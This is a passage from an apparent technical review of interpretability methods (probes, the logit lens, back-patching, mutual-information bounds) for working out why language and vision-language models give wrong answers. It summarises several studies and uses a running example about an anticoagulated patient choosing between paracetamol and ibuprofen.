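For the drug notes, the text-only classifier has to be simple for a different reason. The anticoagulant is written in the note, so a second language model given the note would identify it almost every time. The useful comparison is with word counts, because it shows whether the property is easier to read from the hidden states than from the words.

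Multiple-choice prompts create another leak. If prompts about patients on anticoagulants offer paracetamol more often than other prompts do, the options alone predict the property. Sion had a related problem when testing whether hidden states encode the route a model didn't choose in a small symbolic world. The first probe got both members of a pair right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, against 19.5% for a baseline given only the text and the chosen action. A later analysis showed that identifying the chosen candidate could reveal the answer by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the correct answer switched but the choice, the candidates and certain vectors representing them were bit-for-bit identical. A probe given only those fixed items must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. The new probe scored 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable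 from guessing. Sion also warns that guessing doesn't always get both members of a pair right a quarter of the time. The rate can reach one half if the guesses tend to be opposite in the two worlds.

Deleting the medication line tests whether the rest of the note reveals the drug, for instance by mentioning an irregular heartbeat. Vo and colleagues ran the equivalent test with images by replacing each picture with a white canvas, and dropped every question that any of their four models could still answer. Splitting by source matters most when the labels correlate with the source. If an anticoagulation clinic supplied most of the "yes" notes and a hay-fever clinic most of the "no" notes, the probe may only have learned to distinguish the clinics' letterheads. It should then be trained on some clinics and tested on others, with both values present in each.

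### Detecting a wrong value

To detect misencoding, the researcher trains the probe only on notes the model answered correctly, tests it on held-out notes the model also answered correctly, and then applies it unchanged to the errors. If an error concerns a man who does take apixaban, an estimate near 1 means that the hidden state encodes the right value, and the error probably arises later in the computation. An estimate near 0 suggests misencoding. An estimate near 0.5 means that the property is missing or takes a form the probe hasn't learned. The researcher uses the probe's scores on the held-out notes to decide what counts as near.

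The training notes must include patients who take anticoagulants and patients who don't. A model that recommends paracetamol to everyone will be right about some patients by luck, so it is safer to use matched pairs of notes in which the model answered correctly for both.

Training the probe on all the notes with their true labels can hide the failure the researcher is looking for. Suppose a patient's note contains "denies chest pain" and the model wrongly encodes the pain as present. The hidden state then contains both the wrong value and a trace of the word "denies". Let $v$ be the value the model encodes and $c$ the cue from the raw word, with +1 for present and −1 for absent, and let the probe's score be $\alpha v + \beta c$. If the cue always matches the truth, then $v = c$ when the model encodes the symptom correctly and $v = -c$ when it doesn't. Training on all the notes gives $c$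 more weight than $v$, because $v$ is sometimes wrong. The probe then outputs "absent" for misread denials, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model encoded them correctly but ignored them.

Training on correct answers removes the pressure to ignore $v$, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe uses $v$, because $v$ and $c$ agree on every training note. On the errors, the score becomes $(\alpha - \beta)v$, so its sign depends on which weight is larger. Including correct notes in which the cue doesn't predict the property fixes this. For example, when the training set has both "denies missing any doses of apixaban" and "denies taking apixaban", only $v$ separates the two groups.

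Subhnil and colleagues show how much a probe's design can matter. They compared failed reasoning that one step had made unrecoverable with failed reasoning that another attempt could have rescued. A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct scored the unrecoverable kind higher in 76% of random comparisons. A second probe, trained partly on how often fresh attempts succeeded, did so in only 40%. Both probes read the same layers of the same 8-billion-parameter model, but they also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the gap. A researcher with only one of these probes would not have seen that the hidden states also supported the opposite ordering.

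### Negation in medical image-text models

Negated findings cause errors in real medical models. In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) studied models that turn an X-ray and a caption into one vector each and score the match by the angle between them. From 6,965 chest X-ray studies, they built pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in how they described a healthy finding, such as "no cardiomegaly" (no enlarged heart) in one version and "normal heart size" in the other. Two radiologists reviewed the wording. All seven medical models did worse on the negated version. For CLIP, a general model of the same type, the gap was 15.4 points.

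The image vector is the same for both versions, so the difference in matching score must come from the text side. To find where, the team ran a caption such as "no edema", replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from "severe edema", and measured what share of the difference this removed. The effect was concentrated in layers 0 to 3, dropped sharply at layer 4, and partly returned later at the token that ends the caption. The early peak is weaker evidence than it looks, since replacing the vector for "no" with the one for "severe" in the first layer is almost the same as changing the word. The later rise is more informative and suggests that the end token collects the negation from the earlier words. Because "severe" replaced "no", the effect also mixes severity with negation.

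The team then fine-tuned CLIP on negated captions, making larger updates in layers where the measured effect was stronger. This cut the gap from 15.4 to 2.8 points, compared with 9.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the full method's sets of competing captions, so layer weighting may not explain the whole difference. We also can't tell from the benchmark scores whether the original text vector encoded pneumonia as present or only barely encoded the "no". A probe trained on captions that the model matched correctly could help distinguish these two cases.

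### When the probe finds nothing

A failed probe is much harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models on twelve simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or past tense. For each of the 72 combinations, Nadaf took the average hidden state after prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average after prompts without them, and added the difference to the hidden state in new runs, a method called *steering*. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. Nadaf also used the logit lens, which applies a model's own final scoring step to intermediate layers, to check whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens in unsteered runs.

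In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked although the logit lens failed at every layer. A small neural network trained as a probe could decode the answer in five of these, but no decoder Nadaf tried could do so in the other five. Control tasks exposed six false positives in a task about the colours of objects, where probes had put the right answer in their top ten more than 82% of the time by relying on how common each colour was.

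The added direction may work like an instruction that lets later layers compute an answer that wasn't there before, so these five combinations don't prove that the unsteered states already contained the answer. Nadaf's own analysis supports this interpretation, because the directions didn't correspond to answer words when read through the logit lens. Still, the result shows that a model can produce an answer even when no available decoder finds it beforehand.

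Poor labels can also make a probe fail. Subhnil and colleagues trained one to find the step at which a chain of reasoning became unrecoverable. In all ten runs, it did no better than a rule that always picks a step at the same fraction of the chain's length. They suspect noise in the labels, which they had estimated from only 4 to 16 fresh attempts at each step. Before reporting that the model doesn't encode the anticoagulant, a researcher should check that the same kind of probe, with the same positions and number of notes, can find something the model certainly handles, such as the patient's sex. If it can, a nonlinear probe and more positions are worth trying. If those also fail, the researcher should report which probes and positions they tried.

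### Estimating how many errors had the evidence

Veikherman and colleagues used probes to estimate how often a model answers wrongly despite encoding the right evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the image positions covering the object and counted how many rival colours ranked below the correct one. One logistic probe combined these scores across layers, and a second probe checked for evidence of the object itself. Together, the two probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. By this measure, the evidence was encoded in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

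A probe makes mistakes of its own, so these raw shares need correcting. Let $q$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds the evidence and $\mu$ the share in which it is really encoded. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate (how often the probe finds evidence that is there) and $f$ the false-positive rate (how often it finds evidence that isn't). Then

$$q = t\mu + f(1-\mu), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

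The corrected rate is the observed rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose the probe for anticoagulants detects the property in 60% of the errors. Its true-positive rate is 90%, measured on correctly answered notes about patients on anticoagulants, and its false-positive rate is 30%, measured on the same notes with the medication line deleted. The corrected rate is then $(0.6 - 0.3)/(0.9 - 0.3)$, or 50%.

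This assumes that the probe's error rates are the same on the model's errors as on the notes used to measure them, which is doubtful. The property may be encoded more faintly in the cases the model gets wrong, which lowers $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, the answer rises to 67%. Those cases may also contain misleading wording, which raises $f$. With $f$ at 0.45 and $t$ back at 0.9, the answer falls to 33%. If $t$ and $f$ are close together, small sampling errors change the result a lot. A result below 0 or above 100% means that the sample was too small or that the rates were different on the model's errors.

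Veikherman and colleagues avoid estimating both rates by calculating bounds. The probe finds nothing in a share $1-q$ of the errors, and this share must be at least $(1-f)(1-\mu)$, the part that comes from errors with no evidence. Therefore

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{1-q}{1-f}$$

They can't observe $1-f$ on real errors, so they add noise to the object in the same images and use $n$, the share of images in which the probe then finds nothing. The lower bound holds as long as $1-f$ is at least $n$, and it is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For the upper bound, they blur everything around the object and divide $q$ by the share of errors in which the probe then finds the evidence. Blurring barely raised that share, so the upper bound is not very informative.

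For LLaVA, the published figures imply an $n$ of about 0.69, so the lower bound holds for a false-positive rate of up to about 31%. The noise was mild enough to leave the object identifiable, so some noisy images probably still carried real evidence, which makes the bound cautious. But noise can also confuse a probe in ways that missing evidence in a clear photograph doesn't. If the false-positive rate on real errors were 50%, LLaVA's lower bound would drop to about 69% and Qwen's to 40%.

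A further test gives the diagnosis some support. Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but about three quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained. Both the probe and this test relied on human annotations of where the object was, whereas the models had to find it themselves. The "utilization failures" therefore include cases in which the colour never reached the answer position as well as cases in which it did but the model gave another answer.

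## Following the property to the decision layer

Suppose the probes show that the hidden states at the end of the medication line encode the anticoagulant, with the right value. The model produces its answer from a different position, perhaps hundreds of tokens later, so the researcher has to follow the property from the note to the decision layer and, if it stops being readable on the way, find out why.

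### Persistence across layers and positions

Since processing can't add mutual information, the full set of hidden states can't gain information about the patient as it passes through the model. If $Y$ is the property, $H^{(l)}$ the set of hidden states at all positions after layer $l$, and $I$ mutual information, then

$$I(Y; H^{(l+1)}) \leq I(Y; H^{(l)})$$

A single position can gain information, though, because attention draws on the positions before it:

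$$I(Y; h_i^{(l+1)}) \leq I(Y; h_{\leq i}^{(l)})$$

The right-hand side covers every position up to $i$, so it can be much larger than $I(Y; h_i^{(l)})$. At the answer position, the starting vector comes from the prompt's last token, perhaps a colon, so it is the same for every patient. Anything that position later encodes about apixaban must have arrived through attention.

Attention in each layer reads the states that the previous layer produced. If the states over the medication line stop encoding the drug after layer 20, attention in layer 21 can no longer read it there. The answer position must already have the fact or get it from another position that has a copy. Copying leaves the original in place, so a fact can be readable at several positions at once.

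The model discards the last layer's output everywhere except at the answer position. A fact can therefore disappear from the medication line in that layer's output without affecting the answer, or remain there even if the model never used it.

Suppose a probe at the end of the medication line scores 0.94 after layer 16, and the same probe scores 0.55 on the states after layer 24. The model may have erased the fact, moved it to another position, or encoded it in a different format. To tell these apart, the researcher retrains the probe on layer 24, tries a nonlinear probe, and then repeats both at every position from the drug's name onwards.

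| Result after the drop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A retrained linear probe works at the same position | The encoding changed direction |
| Only a nonlinear probe works there | The encoding is no longer linear |
| No probe works there, but one works at a later position | The fact moved |
| No probe works at any position | The fact is lost, or is in a form these probes miss |

The controls from the previous section still apply, especially for the nonlinear probe. As a further check, the probe can be tested on the starting vector at the answer position. This vector is the same for all patients, so any probe that beats guessing on it has a leak somewhere.

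A change of format can cause a failure. The researcher can train a new probe for every layer, but the model's later layers have fixed weights. If those weights respond to the old direction, a probe may still read the fact while the fact has no effect on the layers that should use it.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which applies the model's own output map to an earlier layer, lets a researcher read intermediate states without a trained probe that might learn the task by itself. For the two painkillers, it gives

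$$m^{(l)} = (u_{\text{paracetamol}} - u_{\text{ibuprofen}}) \cdot \mathsf{Norm}(h^{(l)})$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the state at the answer position after layer $l$. At the last layer, $m^{(l)}$ is the logit margin itself.

The state may encode the property even when the lens doesn't detect it. Like the logit margin, $m^{(l)}$ depends on a single direction, apart from the rescaling, and the state may encode the anticoagulant in another. The lens also detects only what the model has already turned into a preference for particular words. "Takes an anticoagulant" gives paracetamol a lead only once some layer has applied the rule about NSAIDs. In early layers, the states may also differ too much in format from those the output map was trained on for the scores to mean much.

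In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) test models on images of a set of red dots and a set of blue dots that differ by one shift, rotation or change of scale. In one type of question, the model must name the direction the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 47 to 52% on the benchmark, close to guessing, while three leading commercial models scored 77 to 83%.

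At the answer position of the open models, the logit lens picked the correct word from pairs such as "left" and "right" only 48 to 51% of the time, at every layer. Linear probes trained on the same position distinguished left from right with 80 to 86% accuracy at the last layer, and did about as well at earlier layers. Removing the answer options from the prompt changed the probes' accuracy by less than 3 points, so they weren't relying on the list of options.

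The team also measured the angle between the probe's direction and the direction that separates the two words in the output map. It was 81 to 88°, where two random directions would be about 90° apart. The cosine was at most 0.16, so moving a hidden state along the probe's direction shifts the margin at most 16% as much as an equal move along the word direction, again ignoring the rescaling.

The angle doesn't predict behaviour well, however. After fine-tuning, models that chose correctly 94 to 98% of the time still had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.11. A probe's weights also depend on the noise they cancel, so they don't have to point in the direction in which the two classes differ. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the lens's is stronger evidence than the angle that the lens missed something.

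### From the image to the answer

Vision-language models are convenient for tracing a property because the image encoder provides a natural starting point. The encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors. In most designs, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses, and the language model processes them alongside the tokens of the question. A researcher can check whether the encoder captured the property and then follow it through the language layers.

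Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, paired four encoders with the same language model and gave them six visual tasks. In low-level matching, a dot marks a point in one photograph, and the model has to find the same point among four candidates in a second photograph of the scene. To measure what the encoder's vectors supported, the researchers compared the vector at the marked point with the vectors at the four candidates and picked the most similar one. They used other simple readouts for other tasks, and trained one only for judging depth. These are the results for the encoder DINOv2:

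| Task | Readout from the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

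Showing the full model the real image instead of a blank one added at most 8.4 percentage points, and on two tasks the blank image gave better results. Scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four points probably reflect a bias toward certain answer letters, since the models' choices were uneven even without an image.

Fu and colleagues repeated the readout layer by layer for four of the tasks to see whether the language model had degraded the visual information. The image positions kept most of the signal. DINOv2's signal dropped sharply in the last layer for two tasks, which they attribute to a shift from preserving features to producing words. That drop can't have caused the wrong answers, because the model doesn't use the last layer's output at the image positions.

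This rules out one kind of transmission failure, the loss of visual detail at the image positions. The experiment didn't test whether the detail reached the answer position. It also didn't show whether the model ever computed which points matched, because the researchers' own code made that comparison. If the model never computed the matches, the error would be a representation failure, as with the compatible cards in the study by Dai and colleagues.

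Some further evidence points to transmission. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model gave larger gains than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector with the same number of trainable weights. In the matching tasks, the language model's attention to the marked points and their labels increased after fine-tuning. So the original model may not have retrieved the information at those points, although fine-tuning could also have taught it to make the comparison.

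A nonlinear readout leads to much the same conclusion. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and the models almost never answered correctly. They then trained a network to redraw pictures from the last-layer states at the image positions, using only ordinary photographs, so the network had no examples of extra legs to copy. Two annotators found the unusual number of legs in 93.4 to 97.8% of the redrawn pictures, depending on the model.

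The last layer's states at these positions have no effect on the answer, but they can contain only what earlier layers passed on. The legs must therefore have been encoded throughout the language model, where attention could have reached them. Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode the visual evidence and fail to use it. But a vector that preserves a picture of five legs may not encode the number five, and in this experiment people did the counting. The models could have failed to count the legs, or counted them without the result reaching the answer position.

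The most direct evidence of transmission failure comes from a study of charts. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked three models about simple scatter plots with up to 16 points, each a distinct combination of shape and colour. For every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of a particular object, such as the red square, and tested them on combinations of coordinates left out of training.

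The probes recovered the coordinates with 100% accuracy in all three encoders but were less accurate in the language layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply and didn't recover. In LLaMA-3.2, it rose gradually but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3, it stayed relatively high. The models' answers followed a similar pattern. InternVL3 listed coordinates almost perfectly even on crowded plots, while LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy peaked at 60% on plots with two points and fell to 20% on crowded ones. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% to 20%.

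If coordinates fail to reach the language layers, supplying them as text should help. Doing so substantially improved LLaMA-3.2's and LLaVA-OneVision's answers to basic questions, such as the distance between two points. When the models listed the coordinates themselves and worked from those lists, they improved much less or got worse, so the gain came more from the correct values than from the list format. Together with the probe results, this makes transmission failure the likely diagnosis for LLaVA-OneVision. However, Tartaglini and colleagues used only linear probes, so the language layers might still encode the coordinates nonlinearly. LLaMA-3.2 is harder to classify because several of its layers draw directly on the encoder's output, so they can access the coordinates even when the language model's own states don't contain them.

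Gazak and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision and found that the left-right signal did reach the answer position. The same 7-billion-parameter model can apparently lose the coordinates of single points but keep the direction of a shift between two groups of points. Transmission therefore has to be tested separately for each property, since a model that passes on a patient's age may still lose the drug list.

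*Sophon* is also the only one of these studies that probed the answer position. Its results rule out a complete loss of the signal on the way to the decision layer, but some of it may have been lost. The paper compares the 80 to 86% accuracy at the answer position with 83 to 85% in the encoders. The encoder figure is an average over shifts and changes of scale, where probe accuracy was 97 to 100%, and rotations, where it was 57 to 78%. Left versus right is a shift, so 97 to 100% is probably the fairer comparison.

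The signal could also have arrived in a form that the model couldn't turn into an answer. To test this, the team fine-tuned different parts of the language model on 1,000 examples. Training only the early and middle layers recovered 96 to 102% of the gain from training the whole language model, while training only the last few layers recovered −3 to 17%. Gazak and colleagues infer that the earlier layers don't encode the signal in a form that the last layers can convert into the right word.

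That would be a transmission failure of form, since the property has to arrive in a usable state. However, this explanation is in some tension with the probe results. If a linear probe can distinguish left from right at the last layer, a small change to the last few layers should be enough to connect that signal to the two words. Training didn't produce such a change, perhaps because the 1,000 examples covered several types of question. The fine-tuning results show where this training procedure could repair the model, which may not be where the original computation went wrong.

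### Arriving too late

A property can also reach the answer position after the layers that would use it have run. Suppose layers 10 to 20 contain the weights that link anticoagulants to the danger of NSAIDs. If attention brings the information about apixaban to the answer position only in layer 28, the model cannot apply the rule there before it answers. A probe at the last layer would find the property, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

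Researchers have studied this mostly with two-hop questions, such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" The model has to identify the inventor before it can recall anything about his mother. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that lower layers identify the intermediate person and upper layers use that result for the second step. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for the second.

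In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue that questions about images create the same problem. To say which country a photographed glacier is in, a model has to recognise the glacier as, for example, Perito Moreno and then recall that Perito Moreno is in Argentina. When the name appears in text, early layers retrieve such facts at the tokens of the name. If the model recognises the glacier in a photograph only in its middle layers, it is too late for those early layers to retrieve the country.

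The team tested 14 vision-language models, keeping only questions about things that the model had correctly identified in the picture. They compared each model's answers with those of the text-only model it was built on. For models trained on images from the start, they used the model's own answers to text as the comparison. Eleven of the 14 did worse with images. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 44% to 28% and LLaVA-MORE-8B from 41% to 23%, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way. Some of the declines were only 2 or 3 points on 1,000 questions and may be due to chance.

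Linear probes supported the explanation. In three LLaVA models, the probes identified the pictured object poorly in the early layers, and their accuracy rose sharply only in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did little or no worse with images, the probes were accurate throughout. However, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the question. The early recall layers would have to work wherever the object is first encoded, which may be at the image positions, and the LLaVA models could have recognised the object there earlier than these probes suggest.

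*Back-patching*, which *Hopping Too Late* introduced for two-hop questions in text, directly tests whether information arrives too late for the model to use. The researcher takes a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer in a second run of the same prompt. The inserted state comes from the model's own processing of that prompt, so it adds no outside information. If a wrong answer becomes correct, the necessary information was present, and the model could use it when it arrived sooner. *Hopping Too Late* reports that back-patching often corrected wrong answers.

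Back-patching worked less well for images. For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues selected 100 questions that the model got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. Back-patching corrected 13% of them on average. A second method copied the outputs of the text-only model's early MLP layers, recorded at the object's name, into the vision-language model. This corrected 35%, compared with 16% when the team inserted the same outputs at random positions.

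The 35% shows that those early outputs matter, but it is weak evidence about timing. The copied outputs come from a model that had read the name, so they may already contain the fact about Argentina. The researchers also inserted them at the position they estimated would move the answer furthest towards the text model's, which gave this method an advantage over random placement. Back-patching is the cleaner test, and its 13% leaves most of the errors unexplained. However, it may understate the problem, because for the two smaller models the team took states from layers 6 to 16 of 32, possibly before those models had fully recognised the object.

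Another way to make the fact available in earlier layers is to have the model write before it answers. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through every layer, starting with the first, like any other text. With such a prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B improved by 9 points while its text-only counterpart gained 1. LLaVA-MORE-8B gained 5 points, the same as its counterpart, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 1. Only the LLaVA-1.5-13B result points clearly to the fact arriving too late, and even there the written reasoning could have helped in other ways.

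Some failures at the second step aren't caused by timing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the model retrieved the intermediate result correctly, but higher layers often didn't use it. Back-patching can help distinguish these failures from timing failures if the researcher adds a few controls.

For the man with the sore knee, the researcher could save the state at the answer position after layer 24, where the anticoagulant has become readable, and insert it after layer 12 in a second run. If "paracetamol" now scores higher than "ibuprofen", a plausible cause of the original error is that the information appeared too late for the model to use it. Doing the same with the matched note, "stopped apixaban in March", should leave "ibuprofen" ahead. If it doesn't, the intervention pushes the model towards paracetamol even when the patient no longer takes an anticoagulant.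 The researcher should also choose the two layers on one set of notes and report the result on another, since some pair of layers will probably correct a few answers by chance.

If the answer doesn't change, the property may still be appearing too late, because the layers after 12 may be unable to process a state in the format of layer 24. It helps to try neighbouring pairs of layers and to run the test on notes the model already answers correctly. If back-patching ruins those answers, the inserted state is disrupting the computation and the test is inconclusive.

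## Separating lost information from a wrong final choice

Suppose a probe finds the fact about apixaban in the decision layer, but the model still answers "ibuprofen". The fact may not have affected the logits, or it may have affected them but left ibuprofen with the highest one.

Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the decision layer's vector, $S$ the logits of the possible answers, and $\hat{Z}$ the possible answer with the highest logit. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$, so information about $Z$ can only shrink along the way:

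$$I(Z;R) \geq I(Z;S) \geq I(Z;\hat{Z})$$

How much information $S$ keeps depends on which logits it includes. A model typically computes tens of thousands of logits or more from a vector of a few thousand numbers, so the complete list is usually enough to recover the vector, apart from its overall scale. If $S$ includes only the logits of two painkillers, it can leave out nearly all the information in the vector.

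### Replies outside the list of answers

Before asking why the model chose the wrong drug, the researcher should check that it chose a drug at all. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, measure this with two margins. In their main task, the prompt assigns a word to each of two keys (KEY1 = apple, KEY2 = banana), puts filler text after each, and asks for the value of KEY1. The possible answers form a list $C$ of about 50 words, each a single token. With $s(x)$ for the logit of token $x$, the margins are

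$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} s(v) - \max_{x \notin C} s(x)$$

$$\text{ValueGap} = s(Z) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq Z} s(v)$$

If the gate margin is negative, the reply starts with something outside the list, and the model has not entered what Karim and colleagues call answer mode. If the gate margin is positive and the value margin is negative, the model picks a wrong candidate. Suppose the logits for the man with the sore knee are 9 for "The", 8 for "paracetamol" and 7 for "ibuprofen". The gate margin is −1 and the value margin is +1. The reply breaks the instruction to name only a drug, but the model ranks the two drugs correctly.

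With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 10.7% of 800 prompts correctly, and 65% of its errors were wrong candidates. With 512 tokens, accuracy fell to 0.3%, and wrong candidates rose to 97.7% of errors. Karim and colleagues conclude that choosing the wrong candidate is the dominant failure when the task is hard. However, the mix of errors depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Their filler repeated the competing word a dozen times to provoke wrong choices. When the filler repeated one neutral token instead, 79% of the errors at 256 tokens and 99% at 512 were answers outside the candidate list.

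Scoring only the written reply can hide good performance. In a variant with a single key and a repeated decoy word, Qwen2.5-3B's reply was correct 24.0% of the time, but the correct word was the top candidate 90.7% of the time. Larger models can have the same problem. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from premises and told them to reply YES or NO. Qwen3-8B gave neither word in 113 of 1,200 replies, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8%, below the 93.2% of the 4-billion-parameter version. When the researchers instead compared the logits of the two words, the larger model scored 94.3% and the smaller one 92.3%.

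### Available and used information

For the wrong-candidate errors, Karim and colleagues compare what the decision layer contains with what the answer reveals:

$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(Z;R), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(Z;\hat{Z}), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

They call the ratio $\eta$ routing efficiency. It lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret a low value as a sign that information is present but not used.

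To show that the information was present, Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the decision layer to predict the correct word, using half of the prompts, and tested it on the other half. On wrong-candidate errors with 256 tokens of filler, the probe predicted the correct word 73.9% of the time. A probe halfway through the network was correct 8.3% of the time, and one on the starting vectors 1.9%. They compare these figures with a chance level of 2%, or one word in 50.

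An inequality due to Fano converts accuracy into information. If $M$ answers are equally likely and the error rate is $\varepsilon$, then

$$I(Z;\hat{Z}) \geq \ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

$$h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Fully identifying one of 50 words takes $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ nats. In the run used for the probe, the model's top candidate was correct on 25.5% of prompts, so $\varepsilon = 0.745$ and the bound is

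$$3.912 - 0.568 - 2.899 \approx 0.445$$

which Karim and colleagues report as 0.45 nats. For the probe, $\varepsilon = 0.261$ and

$$3.912 - 0.574 - 1.016 \approx 2.32$$

The 0.45 nats is only a lower bound on the information in the model's answers, so subtracting it from 2.32 doesn't show that the model wasted 1.9 nats. Answers of a given accuracy carry this minimum when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong words. A model that always names the word after the correct one on the list has zero accuracy and a bound of almost zero, yet its answers reveal the correct word exactly, so they carry all 3.91 nats. Karim and colleagues write that a high error rate implies low used information, but a lower bound can't show that. They do warn that the 2.32 isn't a formal bound, since it comes from errors only, where the 50 words may no longer be equally likely.

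The available information, $I_{\text{avail}}$, is also hard to interpret. Because the prompt states the correct value, the true $I_{\text{avail}}$ may be close to its maximum even where no practical probe finds anything, as with the encrypted messages discussed earlier. A linear probe measures usable information instead.

Despite its name, used information measures what someone could learn about $Z$ from the answer, not whether $Z$ influenced the answer. Suppose a model ignores the medication line and recommends paracetamol whenever a note mentions an irregular heartbeat. Many patients with an irregular heartbeat take anticoagulants, so the recommendations still carry information about anticoagulant use. The measure can also miss influence. In the running example, the top answer is "ibuprofen" with or without apixaban, so the used information is zero even though apixaban shifts the logit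 margin.

### A wrong choice without lost information

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, illustrate this problem with a small example. $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the decision layer contains $Z$, and the logits of the two answers are $S = (0, Z-2)$.

| Correct answer | Logit of 0 | Logit of 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
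| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0. Whenever it is wrong, a probe on the decision layer gives the correct answer. $\eta$ is zero because a constant answer carries no information about $Z$. But the logit of 1 also determines $Z$ exactly, so all the information about $Z$ reaches the logits and is lost only when the model picks the larger logit. A probe that succeeds where the model fails therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the logits.

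Villuri and colleagues found nearly the same thing in a real model. Half of their 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises. Each of the others contained one edit that made it invalid, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200, so the margin of YES over NO was always positive, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). Raising the cutoff for YES from zero to about 2.93 increased accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The researchers chose the cutoff on 29 logical structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure.

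A probe at layer 18 of the same model reached 0.964, so the margin had lost a little of the signal. Part of the signal had little to do with logic. A probe on hidden states from prompts without the premises still reached 0.817, probably because many of the edited sentences were less plausible on their own.

Comparing the probe with the margin helps identify the type of failure. If both separate the cases well but the answers are still wrong, the cutoff is the likely problem. If only the probe separates them, information about the property isn't reaching the difference between those two logits, and no cutoff will help much. If neither separates them, the researcher hasn't found any information that the model could have failed to use.

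Villuri and colleagues also found a margin that was informative but reversed. They told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, the margin's AUROC was 0.03, so the model nearly always favoured the wrong letter. Its logits distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but moving the cutoff couldn't correct the answers because the model had swapped the letters' meanings.

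Ravulapalli and Chadha propose testing whether the logits omit information by training one decoder on the decision layer and another on the logits, then comparing them on the same errors. They tried this with Pythia-1.4B, a model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. Each prompt gave six entities one task each from a pool of 25 task words, then asked for one entity's task. The test prompts used new wording. They compared the decoders by log loss, the average negative log probability assigned to the correct word.

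| Copy of the model | Errors | Logit decoder's loss minus state decoder's | 95% interval | Accuracy from the state | Accuracy from the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (step 1,000) | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Late (step 143,000) | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% | 18.1% |

In the late copy, a decoder reading the decision layer had no detectable advantage over one reading the logits. This is a weak test, because neither decoder clearly beat the 16.7% accuracy expected from guessing among the six tasks in the prompt, and two decoders that have learned so little will score similarly whatever the decision layer contains. In another experiment with the same late copy, a probe at a selected layer found the correct word in 225 of 272 errors.

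The early copy shows how far the fitted decoders can be from the ideal. The logits are computed from the decision layer, so the best possible decoder of that layer can't do worse than the best possible decoder of the logits. A difference of −1.811 means that the fitted state decoder gave high probability to wrong answers, which isn't surprising with about 20 training examples per word. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge these limits and claim only that the gap between probe and answer doesn't establish a bottleneck at the last step. That claim holds, mainly because of the two-logit example.

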